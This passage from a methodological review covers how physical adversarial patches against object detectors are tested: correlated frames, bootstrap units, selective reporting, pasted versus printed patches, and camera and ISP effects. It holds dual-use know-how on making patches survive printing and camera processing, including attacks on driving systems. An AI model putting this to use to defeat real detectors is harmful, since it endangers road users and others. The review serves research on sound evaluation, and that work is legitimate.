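In this formula, n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and r is the correlation between results within a drive. The correlation is 0 if frames from one drive are no more alike than frames from different drives, and 1 if every frame in a drive gives the same result. Ten drives of 30 frames with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19 independent trials. For an ASR of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points with 19 trials, but treating the 300 frames as independent would give a margin of only about 6 points. Doubling the number of drives would raise the effective number of trials from 19.4 to 38.7, while filming the same drives at twice the frame rate would raise it only to 19.7 if r stayed the same.

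The tester rarely knows r in advance, so Krishnamachari's safe default is to reduce each run to one number and calculate intervals from those numbers. For a patch test, the number could be 1 or 0 for whether the attack met the success criterion during the drive, or the length of the longest gap in detection.

Woo and Lee's physical dataset has 7,351 frames but covers only three cars and two sites. In sunlight in the car park, the roof patch left 51% of a stationary car's detection score in one series of frames and 75% in another. More frames of the same cars would make these figures more precise, but would not show how the patch would perform on a fourth car. Yan and colleagues report 20 "independent experiments" at each distance and angle, but do not describe what changed between them. If the volunteer, the print and the room stayed the same, the effective number of independent trials is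 probably below 20.

### Choosing what to resample

Many researchers calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new sample from their results, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate the success rate. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the interval. The items drawn must be whole independent units, and the right unit depends on the claim.

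For a claim about one printed patch on one car, the unit to resample is the drive. For a claim about cars in general, it is the car, with all its drives kept together. If the claim is about a design that anyone might print, the tester needs several printed copies and should resample those, because two prints of one file can differ in colour and mounting. Bagley and colleagues' screen removes these differences, which makes it good for comparing designs but leaves print variation unmeasured.

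Showing that one method of designing patches beats another requires several optimisation runs, because a method can produce a different patch each time. Shrestha and colleagues compared a decal restricted to printable colours with an unrestricted version on six segmentation models of one type. In a single run per version, the restricted decal had a larger attack gain on all six models. After three runs per version, its advantage was clear on three models and uncertain on two, and the unrestricted decal did slightly better on the sixth.

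When a bootstrap resamples large units, such as whole vehicles, there are often only a few to draw from. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated test set has 2,534 views but only three vehicles, so each bootstrap sample consists of three vehicles drawn with replacement. Any given vehicle fills all three places in 1 sample in 27, or 3.7% of the time. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% of samples at each end, so it can exclude zero only if the attack works on every vehicle separately.

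Results from seven units can also be misleading. In the printed trial, the decal lowered detection confidence by an average of 0.024, and the bootstrap interval across the seven poses was 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But confidence fell by 0.150 in one pose, and without that pose the average drop was 0.003. Shrestha and colleagues treated the pose as an anomaly and did not claim an effect. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than about eight units.

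### Selective demonstration

Even a well-calculated interval is misleading if the researcher chose which results to include after seeing them. The simplest case is a figure made from the best frame of a video. A detector that misses a clean object in 1% of frames will miss it, on average, in three frames of a 300-frame clip, so a picture of an undetected object is easy to obtain without any attack.

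Pictures of several scenes are more persuasive but still do not give a success rate. *PhysPatch* (2025), a paper on patches against driving systems built on multimodal language models, presents ten real scenes and illustrates the attack on four "representative" ones. An attack that worked in half of all scenes would succeed in at least four out of ten 83% of the time. The standard deviations in *PhysPatch* come from three runs of the attack with different random seeds, so they do not measure variation between printed scenes.

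Shrestha and colleagues handle illustrations better. They explain in one figure's caption that its examples come from 181 successes among 1,800 usable views, so the reader knows that only about one view in ten was a success. They drew the examples in another figure from usable views regardless of outcome, and most of those examples are failures.

Failed attempts are harder for readers to discover. The Two Six Technologies blog post *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* describes two attempts to hide a person from a detector that were left out of a forthcoming paper. The first used about 70 small squares of duct tape, and the second used cardboard and face masks covered in tape. Both designs came from a simulation meant to defeat the detector, and both failed when built. The simulation kept every piece facing the camera and ignored shadows, whereas real tape bends around the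 body and cardboard does not stay in place. Papers normally leave out prototypes, and the final design may work well, but readers who see only that design cannot tell how often designs that work in simulation also work when built.

Bagley and colleagues criticise earlier work for presenting isolated successes, but they did not report some of their own physical results. They tested their patches on detectors other than the one used to make them, and state that the results were "not good enough to be reported". It is useful to know that they ran these tests, but publishing the numbers would have been more useful.

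Some trials should be excluded, such as those in which the wind tears off the patch. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write the exclusion rules before the experiment, never to exclude a run because of its outcome, and to report how many runs they dropped. If the exclusions affect the result, researchers should report it with and without the excluded trials. Shrestha and colleagues left three pairs out when calculating their upper bound because the equivalent altitude was too low, but they reported the results of those pairs. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of the three, and one of those two was the attack's only success of the session. Including both would give 1 success in 23 and raise the upper bound to about 19%, though this calculation is not in the paper.

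### How much recent tests report

The next table covers eight papers from August 2025 to September 2026. This small sample shows how reporting varies, but not how common each practice is. Two of the papers have not appeared earlier in this report. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a pilot test of a printed patch on bottles, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences against photographed patches. A dash means the description of the physical test gives no figure.

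| Paper | Objects | Patches | Sites | Trials or frames | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | 2 model vehicles | 1 printed design | Indoors and a driveway | 24 pairs, 21 of them in range from 7 poses | Upper bound, and interval by pose |
| Woo and Lee | 3 cars | 2 printed layouts | 2 | 7,351 frames | – |
| Bagley and colleagues | 6 cut-outs | Several, on a screen | 1 laboratory | – | – |
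| Yan and colleagues | Volunteers, number not given | 24 cm prints | – | 20 at each of 9 distance and angle settings | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Vehicles and people, number not given | – | Indoors and outdoors | – | – |
| *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* | 3 bottles | 1 print | – | 4 photographs | – |
| *PhysPatch* | – | – | 10 scenes | Results illustrated for 4 scenes | – |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* | – | 30 | – | 540 frames | – |

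Woo and Lee cite a 2022 study by Andrew Du and colleagues in the caption of their table of physical results, so the table's figures may not be new measurements.

A small test can still be informative if it lists every outcome, as the bottle pilot does. In two of its four photographs, the detector labelled the bottle a chair or a television monitor. In the other two it still reported a bottle, once with a confidence of 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Counting all four as successes gives a lower bound of 47% on the success rate, while counting only the wrong labels gives 10%. The defence comparison instead uses many patches and few repetitions. Its 540 frames average 18 per patch, spread over five light levels, three distances and a range of angles. This is suitable for comparing defences across many patches, but gives little information about any one patch in any one condition.

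Field trials are expensive. Bagley and colleagues cite the time and cost as a reason why so many evaluations stay digital, and a full-size road test also needs a vehicle, a driver and a closed site. One success proves that an attack is possible, which may be all a manufacturer needs to know before looking for a fix. The proof still depends on controls, because the detector has to find the clean object and an object with a blank patch in the same position. One success is also little evidence of how often the attack works. If it came from a single planned attempt, it puts a lower bound of 5% on the success rate, and if the number of attempts is unknown, it shows only that the rate is above zero.

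When the budget is limited, it matters more how a team divides its trials among conditions. Suppose a team can run 60 drives. If it uses 30 for the attack and 30 for a control in one fixed condition, and the attack never succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 9.5%. If it spreads the same drives over ten conditions, with three attack drives and three control drives in each, the upper bound for any condition with no successes is 63%. Spreading the drives out makes sense when the team wants to find any condition in which the attack works. The team should then repeat the most promising condition with new drives, because the drives used to select it tend to overstate the attack's success rate.

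## Comparing digitally pasted patches with printed ones

Pasting a patch into a photograph takes almost no effort, so teams often test many designs digitally and print only the best. This works only if a patch's digital results predict how it will perform when printed. Several studies have compared pasted and printed patches, but most also changed something else, usually the patch's size or the scoring method.

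### How software pastes a patch

The process starts with a photograph and a position for the patch, such as the middle of the box that a detector draws around a car. The software resizes the patch and warps it, which means rotating or tilting it so that its corners land where the corners of a real patch would. It also makes a mask, which gives every pixel a value α: 1 where the patch covers the scene, 0 elsewhere, and something in between along the edges. It then blends the patch and the scene:

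new pixel = (1 − α) × scene pixel + α × patch pixel

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, blending a road pixel of 100 with a patch pixel of 220 gives 160 when α is 0.5. Finally, the software resizes the whole picture to the model's input size, which was 256 × 256 pixels in Woo and Lee's tests.

The scene pixels in this formula have been through a lens, a sensor and the camera's processing, but the patch pixels come straight from a file. The pasted patch can therefore contain colours that no ink produces, and it is sharper and cleaner than its surroundings. It also has no gloss or creases, and if a tree's shadow lies across the car, the shadow stops at the edge of the patch.

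Many testers use expectation over transformation to make up for some of this. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) rotated their pasted patches by up to 20 degrees, varied the brightness and contrast, and added noise. But changing the overall brightness does not reproduce glare in one corner of a patch or a fold down the middle.

### The non-printability score

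The usual way to deal with ink is to penalise unprintable colours while optimising the patch. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced a non-printability score for this purpose in 2016, when they used printed spectacle frames to attack face recognition. Du and colleagues calculate it as follows:

non-printability score = sum, over all pixels in the patch, of the distance to the nearest printable colour

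The distance between two colours is the straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure red is (1, 0, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), each pure red pixel adds about 0.24 to the score. Because the score is a sum over pixels, a patch with twice the width and height scores four times as much for the same colours, so only scores for patches of equal size are comparable.

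A score of zero means that every colour in the patch is on the list of printable colours, but most studies use a generic list, so the tester's own printer may not be able to produce them all. Some studies instead measure which colours their printer produces. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less vivid than requested. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot-control models, photographed a printed colour board, which also captures the effects of the camera and the lighting.

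The score also treats each pixel separately. A fine chequerboard of two printable colours scores zero, although from a distance a camera may record only their average. Gloss, creases and shadows do not affect the score, and neither does the success of the attack. Yuan and Zhang point out that such penalties can improve how a patch is made without solving the problem of how to evaluate it.

There is little evidence on how much the penalty helps. Woo and Lee gave it a fixed weight of 0.01 and did not test other values. Bagley and colleagues dropped it because they displayed their patches on a screen. They also remade an earlier patch without the penalty, and in digital tests the new version was weaker. The detector's average precision was 44.6% with the new patch and 25.0% with the original. Removing a constraint should, if anything, make a digital attack stronger, but they compared only one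 patch of each kind, so the difference may come from variation between optimisation runs.

### APRICOT and the size of the patch

The first large comparison of pasted and printed patches came from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (*APRICOT*, 2019) made 60 patches for appearing attacks, covering ten kinds of object, two shapes and three detectors. They printed the patches about 25 centimetres wide and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs in public places with their phones. The volunteers chose the distances and angles, and in about a quarter of the photographs the printed patch was not lying flat.

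For the digital test, the team pasted each patch into 15 pictures from COCO, a standard image collection. In both tests, an attack succeeded if the detector reported an object with a confidence above 0.3 and a box that sufficiently overlapped the patch. The box needed an intersection over union of only 0.10 with the patch and could be at most twice its size. For a targeted attack to succeed, the detector also had to give the object the chosen label.

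When each patch was tested on the detector used to make it, targeted success fell from 50% for pasted patches to 17% for printed and photographed ones on Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% on SSD and from 39% to 3% on RetinaNet. Printing and photography may not explain the whole drop, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted ones covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%, and larger patches worked better in both tests.

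Braunegg and colleagues break their results down by patch size, counting a patch as small if it covers less than 10% of the picture. Patches were small in 94% of the photographs but only 34% of the pasted pictures. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what the pasted success rate would have been if the pasted pictures had contained the same mix of small, medium and large patches as the photographs.

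| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small | Photographed, small | Pasted, with the photographs' mix of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 8% |

After adjustment for size, the photographed patches do better than the pasted ones on Faster R-CNN, equally well on SSD and worse on RetinaNet. The large drop in targeted success therefore came mostly from the difference in patch size. The adjusted figures are rough, since each rate for small pasted patches comes from only 100 or 110 pictures and 20 patches. They may also favor the pasted patches, because even the small ones covered at least 5% of the picture, more than twice as much as a typical photographed patch.

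Untargeted success followed a different pattern. On the three detectors, it fell from 89%, 70% and 78% for pasted patches to 43%, 20% and 29% for photographed ones. Adjusting the pasted rates for size in the same way lowers them only to 80%, 55% and 62%, which leaves a gap of at least 33 points on each detector. Size may still explain some of that gap, given the differences among small patches. It is also unclear how much of the untargeted success came from the adversarial pattern. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. An ordinary colourful shape might have had the same effect, but the tests included no plain disc or square as a control to measure how often.

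### The same objects with pasted and printed patches

Biton and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same five objects, camera and distance for both kinds of patch. Besides YOLOv3, whose results are given earlier, they tested Faster R-CNN with patches from a related attack. Across both detectors, mean confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a pasted patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The printed patches therefore lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the pasted ones.

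The average combines very different results for different objects. On YOLOv3, the printed patch reduced confidence in the cup from 0.97 to 0.58. Confidence in the car, the stop sign and the bottle fell by 0.03 or less, and confidence in the potted plant rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Excluding the cup, the printed patches had no effect on this detector on average.

The pasted patches didn't often hide objects either. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, they would have succeeded in two of the ten combinations of detector and object, and the printed ones in none. The gap in success rate would be only 20 percentage points, mainly because the digital attack was weak by that standard.

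Biton and colleagues attribute the difference between pasted and printed patches to the printed colours and random variation between photographs. To measure both effects, they recorded the largest change at any single pixel, which averaged 221 out of 255 between pasted and printed patches and 75 between repeated photographs of an unchanged scene. This supports their view that printing changes the image beyond ordinary camera noise, although a slight misalignment at one sharp edge could also produce a large maximum change.

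They conclude that attackers must optimise patches in the physical world to be sure of success. Testing ten combinations at one distance is not enough to support such a general claim. The set-up they describe also has no printability penalty, so the results come from patches that were not designed for printing.

Their alternative is to project the pattern onto the object while a camera records the result and software adjusts the pattern. In one example, Faster R-CNN detected a cup with a confidence of 1.0 without a patch, 0.4 with a digitally pasted patch and 1.0 with a printed one. It missed the cup when they optimised a projected pattern in place. Optimising through a real camera probably helped, but the projected patterns also changed the image more than the printed patches did, and light from a projector behaves differently from ink. Projecting the digitally optimised pattern would show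 how much of the improvement came from the projector alone. The method needs a stationary object, a clear line of sight and a suitable, preferably light-coloured, surface.

### Conflicting results from overhead images

Woo and Lee's digital and physical results for roof patches and strips around a car appear to describe patches from separate optimisation runs. All eleven physical scores, including the figures for sunlight and shade quoted earlier, and the numbers of frames are identical to those that Du and colleagues published in 2021, but the digital scores are different. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that a digital test can pick the wrong design.

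The original study is better evidence, because Du and colleagues printed patches that they had also scored digitally. They found the same reversal. When pasted, the strips reduced the detector's objectness score by an average of 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. The tests also differed in ways other than printing. The digital averages cover the cars in 63 pictures of the street, while the outdoor scores for the strips come from two parked cars in sunlight. They also printed no random patches. A pasted random patch on the roof lowered objectness by 29%, so some of the roof patch's outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof.

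Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch is more reliable because it moves with the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on their exact position around it. This is plausible, but the roof patch was already slightly ahead in their digital test, where it cut mean average precision (mAP) to 6.0% and the strips cut it to 7.5%. By that measure, the physical test did not reverse the digital ranking, so their explanation may not be needed.

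The choice of metric also affected which patches Du and colleagues printed. They optimised some patches under simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of season, but did not print these because they reduced objectness less than the ordinary patches when pasted digitally. When Woo and Lee repeated the digital comparison, the weather-trained patches again reduced objectness less on ordinary pictures, but they lowered mAP more in all three layouts tested. Neither study shows how such patches perform outdoors.

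*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a far worse result for printed patches. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. For the physical test, a drone flying mostly at about 120 metres filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California. The team attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The main patches were 1.2 metres square.

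On the detector trained with drone images, the larger digitally pasted patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found most of the real vehicles, and the drop in mAP came mainly from false detections. In the drone footage, however, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

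They then checked their set-up for mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none, so the printed patterns could still fool a detector. A patch pasted into one of the desert pictures also produced false detections, so the scenery was not preventing them.

Size is the most likely explanation. One of the digital patches was 160 pixels wide on satellite images with 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so it covered a width of 48 metres, about 40 times that of the print. Hartnett and colleagues also suspected scale, and in a digital example they found that shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They do not give the size of the patch they pasted into the desert picture. Pasting it at a width of 1.2 metres would have tested this explanation directly. If it had failed at that size, ink and paper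 could not have been the main problem.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that patches are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with current models and methods, but acknowledge that they tried only one attack and a narrow range of prints. In Du and colleagues' tests, however, printed patches reduced objectness by 25% to 80%. The researchers had optimised these patches at roughly the size they would print, using pictures of the places where they would film. They also filmed from lower down and used a different detector, so it is unclear from these two studies how much of the difference was due to size.

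### A matched print test

To isolate the effect of printing, a tester needs to compare pasted, screen-displayed and printed versions of the same patch, keeping the scene, pose, size and camera the same. With the camera on a tripod, the tester photographs the object with the printed patch attached, then again without it. Software warps the digital file onto the second photograph, exactly where the print was. The tester then photographs a screen showing the same file at the same size and in the same place. The camera's exposure and colour settings have to stay fixed throughout, because a bright screen could otherwise change the whole photograph.

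Bagley and colleagues' screen and cardboard cut-outs are a good basis for the middle version. Their results are not yet a matched comparison, because the team scored pasted patches by average precision and displayed ones by mean detection score. A matched test needs the same detector, success criterion and thresholds throughout.

Scanning the print and pasting the scan into the clean photograph is also worth the few minutes it takes, because it separates the colours and detail lost in the printer from the effects of everything that happens in front of the camera.

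| Comparison | What changes | What a lower attack gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted file and pasted scan | Colour and fine detail | Loss caused by the printer |
| Pasted file and screen | The camera now photographs the patch, and the screen adds its own colours, glow and reflections | Loss from displaying and photographing the pattern |
| Screen and print | Ink and paper replace a lit display, with gloss, creases and shadow | Loss from using a print instead of a screen |
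| Pasted file and print | All the steps from file to photograph | The whole digital-to-physical gap in this set-up |

A screen produces its own light, so a patch shown on one can stay bright in shade where a printed patch would darken. Its range of colours also differs from a printer's. If the patch works better on a screen, the reason may be the screen's brightness rather than a fault in the ink. Repeating the comparison under dimmer and brighter lighting would help to distinguish these explanations.

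Each version also needs a control in the same medium, such as a plain grey patch pasted, displayed and printed. Suppose a test gives these invented results:

| Version | Missed with attack | Missed with grey control | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Screen | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Printed | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The attack gain falls by 15 points from screen to print, although the miss rate with the attack falls by only 5. The difference comes from the printed grey sheet, which causes more misses than the grey screen, perhaps because of glare. A tester without controls would have seen only the 5-point drop and concluded that printing hardly mattered.

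Every version of the patch appears in the same placements (combinations of object, position and camera angle), so the tester can compare results one placement at a time. Suppose the pasted patch works where the displayed one fails in 20% of placements, and the opposite happens in 5%. Detecting that 15-point difference takes about 81 placements by Krishnamachari's rule of thumb for paired tests. Comparing attack gains usually takes more, and repeated photographs of one placement do not count as extra placements.

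## Accounting for the camera and its image processing

A matched print test keeps the camera fixed, so its result applies only to that camera. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying a printed AdvPatch, an earlier attack. The patch hid the person from the detector in 35% of the photographs from a Canon camera and in none of those from an iPhone. To interpret such a difference, a tester needs to know what each camera does to the pattern and how much the results would vary even with the same camera.

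### From the lens to the model's input

A lens spreads the light from each point in the scene over a small area, so fine detail loses contrast before it reaches the sensor. This usually weakens an intricate pattern, but lenses differ in which details they preserve. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) exploited this difference by altering pictures to fool a classifier through a particular lens. They displayed the pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two lenses, with the same image processing and classifier behind both. The alterations fooled the classifier about 90% of the time through the lens they were made for and less than 10% of the time through the other.

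Exposure depends on the shutter time, the aperture and the ISO setting, which amplifies the sensor's signal. Overexposure turns the bright parts of a patch a uniform white, and underexposure hides the dark parts in noise. Exposure also affects how well a model recognises clean objects. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed 1,000 pictures under six kinds of lighting, with 27 manual settings and five automatic shots under each. Choosing the settings to suit the model improved its accuracy by up to 47.58% over the methods they compared it with. Software can imitate only some of this variation. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced an earlier set of 202,000 such photographs, reports that the usual digital alterations do not cover these changes.

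A large white control sheet, like the bright screen in a matched print test, can make the camera's automatic exposure darken the whole picture, including areas the sheet doesn't cover.

The sensor measures only the amount of light, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four filters has one red, one blue and two green. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of image processing in autonomous vehicles, note that some car cameras use clear filters in place of certain colours. A block with one red and three clear filters cannot distinguish green from blue, so a pattern that relies on that contrast loses it. Filters can also determine whether the camera detects an attack pattern. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, project near-infrared patterns onto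 traffic signs. People cannot see these patterns, but many car cameras can detect them because they have no filter to block infrared light.

Image signal processing (ISP) comes next. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each point from the neighbouring points, which blurs fine colour detail and can create false colours along sharp edges. Noise reduction smooths small irregular variations, and may smooth away a fine adversarial pattern along with them. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) gives a formula for the main colour steps, which in words is:

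picture = tone curve (colour matrix × (white-balance gains × demosaiced raw values))

White-balance gains multiply the red, green and blue values by separate amounts so that grey objects look grey. If the camera sets these gains automatically, a large red patch can shift the colours of the whole picture, including those of the object the patch is meant to hide. The colour matrix converts the sensor's colours to standard ones. The tone curve brightens shadows and compresses highlights. A typical curve raises each value to the power 1/2.2, which turns raw brightnesses of 0.05 and 0.10 into 0.26 and 0.35, and 0.85 and 0.90 into 0.93 and 0.95. The same raw difference therefore ends up about four times as large in the dark parts of the picture as in the bright parts.

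Sharpening increases contrast along edges. It can partly restore a pattern that the lens blurred, but it can also exaggerate the outline of any patch, including a blank control.

In Wei and colleagues' photographs, JPEG compression raised the ASR for two versions of a patch they designed, from 70.0% to 90.8% and from 68.3% to 89.2%, even though compression stores fine detail coarsely, which should weaken a pattern. Without a rate for unpatched people in the same compressed photographs, it is unclear whether compression made the patch more effective or made people harder to detect in general.

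Finally, software shrinks the picture to the model's input size. Wei and colleagues' detector used an input 640 pixels wide. If a phone photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, each input pixel replaces about six across the width, and most of the extra detail is lost. Some resizing methods average the pixels, but cruder ones skip some of them, which can turn a fine pattern into a different, coarser one.

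### How much cameras disagree without an attack

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and ran the same classifier on all their photographs. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% for every phone, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone and wrong on another. Two cameras can therefore have the same average success rate but fail on different pictures, so testers should compare cameras scene by scene.

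They then varied one step at a time, again counting pictures that the classifier got right in one version and wrong in another. This happened with 14.11% of pictures when they converted the same raw files with two different programs, as a stand-in for two ISPs. The figure was 9.66% when they saved the pictures in four file formats, 7.6% when they saved them as JPEGs at three quality levels, and only 0.64% when they ran the classifier on different phones with identical image files. The disagreement between phones probably came from how two of them decoded JPEGs, because it disappeared with PNG files.

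### An attack that works through one pipeline

Phan and colleagues had already found that whether an attack works can depend on the ISP, even when the classifier stays the same. They photographed 1,000 pictures on a monitor, added faint adversarial changes to the raw files and processed each file with two commercial ISP chips and two simple software pipelines. In the table, an attack succeeds on its intended pipeline (in bold) if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and on the other pipelines if it gives any wrong label.

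| Attack made for | Movidius Myriad 2 chip | ARM Mali C71 chip | Demosaicing and smoothing | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 chip | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM Mali C71 chip | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

The two software pipelines are identical except that one includes a smoothing filter of the kind used for noise reduction. Attacks made with the filter nearly always worked without it, but attacks made without the filter worked only 40.4% of the time once it was added. This is probably because a pattern has to be fairly coarse to survive smoothing, and a coarse pattern also works without the filter.

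None of these attacks was meant to work on only one pipeline. When Phan and colleagues also optimised for this, the success rate on the intended pipeline stayed above 92%, and no other pipeline misclassified more than 4.8% of the pictures.

The perturbations were faint changes spread over a whole picture, and in the ISP test they never passed through a lens. A bold printed patch has coarser features and may depend less on the ISP. The experiment shows that camera-specific attacks are possible, but not how often a printed patch is camera-specific by accident.

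### The same patches on six cameras

Wei and colleagues tested printed patches. In each scene, one person carried a patch and another, without one, served as a control. They photographed each patch five times with each camera in each of four sessions, for a total of 20 photographs per camera. The detector was YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

They used a simulated camera to design their own patch. They trained a neural network to imitate an adjustable ISP, using 2,270 image pairs from an open-source simulator. Six settings control the simulated processing: gamma (the tone curve), colour correction, brightness and contrast, two kinds of filtering, and hue and saturation. The optimisation alternates between improving the patch and finding the settings that weaken it most, so the final patch has to work under unfavourable processing. For comparison, they made one version without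 the simulated ISP and another with randomly chosen settings.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| New patch, no simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
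| New patch, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| New patch, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The full method raised the mean ASR by about 26 points over the version without a simulated ISP, while random settings did not help. The version without a simulated ISP already scored 70%, however, so most of the improvement over AdvPatch came from something else.

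The evidence that the patches depend on the camera is weaker than it looks. A single photograph changes a camera's success rate by 5 percentage points. If AdvPatch had the same true success rate on all six cameras, results at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in ten, even if every photograph were an independent trial. The contrast between Canon and iPhone looks large partly because they are the two extremes of the six. Results for the version without a simulated ISP span 30 points, but six cameras with an identical true rate of 70% would span about 26 on average. The full method's higher average is a firmer result than its narrow range, which is unsurprising because rates close to 100% have little room to vary.

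With the full method, the patch still failed in five of 120 photographs. The simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and ISO, so the patch might do worse in scenes that are harder to expose.

Wei and colleagues digitally tested nine patches under four simulated ISP settings, and the ASR rose in 35 of the 36 combinations, even though they describe the ISP as a natural defence that weakens attacks. For random noise, the ASR rose from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, so some of the increase may come from processing that makes people harder to detect whatever the patch. Testers therefore cannot assume that a camera's processing will only weaken an attack.

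### Cameras in more recent tests

Attack designers have started to simulate the ISP, and *ISPCloak* (2026) lists Wei and colleagues' patch and a projector attack as examples. Physical tests still often use only one camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) covers every viewing angle and distances from 2 to 15 metres, but with one phone and one thermal camera. Biton and colleagues compared pixel values on a phone, a dash camera and a stereo camera, but only reported results for the stereo camera when they measured how well their printed patches worked.

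Kühr and colleagues criticise the use of phones and semi-professional cameras in research on vehicles, and offer an open-source test rig with adjustable settings for each stage of the pipeline. Their criticism also applies to all six devices that Wei and colleagues used. Zimmer and colleagues used hardware closer to that in cars. They ran most of their tests on a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter and a separate test on a camera with an OnSemi sensor. They chose both because driving systems use similar sensors.

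### Separating the camera from the scene

To compare cameras, a tester should photograph the same placements with each one, both with the patch and with a control. Each result then has five parts:

result = overall average + camera effect + placement effect + combined effect + repeat variation

The camera effect is the difference between one camera's average and the overall average, and the placement effect is the difference between one placement's average and the overall average. The combined effect covers cases such as an attack that works on one camera only at close range. Repeat variation is the variation between photographs taken with the same camera and placement.

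The next table shows two invented tests, with ten photographs for each combination of camera and placement. The numbers are missed detections with the attack. With the control, the detector reliably finds the object in photographs from all three cameras.

| Placement | Test 1, camera A | Test 1, camera B | Test 1, camera C | Test 2, camera A | Test 2, camera B | Test 2, camera C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
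| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The overall attack success rate (ASR) is 33% in both tests. In test 1, the attack works almost only on camera A, where the ASR is 87%, compared with 7% on each of the other cameras. The three placements differ by only 7 points. In test 2, the attack works on every camera but only in the first placement. A tester who used only camera A would have reported 87% for test 1 without knowing that the result was limited to that camera.

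The tester also has to prevent other differences from looking like camera effects. Cameras mounted side by side have slightly different views. In one of Biton and colleagues' tests with a printed patch on a potted plant, the detector's confidence was 0.86 through one lens of a stereo camera, but 0.99 when they took the higher of the two lenses' scores. Swapping the cameras' positions between rounds helps balance out these differences. The tester also needs to take repeated photographs. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice within seconds, without touching the phone, and the classifier labelled one photo "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

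The right camera settings depend on the purpose of the test. To isolate the effect of a print, the tester should set exposure and white balance on the clean scene and then lock them, as in the matched print test. To find out how a product behaves, the tester should leave its automatic controls on and log the shutter time, aperture, ISO and white-balance gains for every frame. The log should also include the firmware version, file format, compression quality, resizing method and the patch's width in pixels at the model's input. A colour chart (a card of printed squares with known colours) helps show whether two cameras or sessions differ in colour processing. The tester should photograph it in the same light as the patch, but remove it before taking the scored photographs because it could affect the automatic settings.

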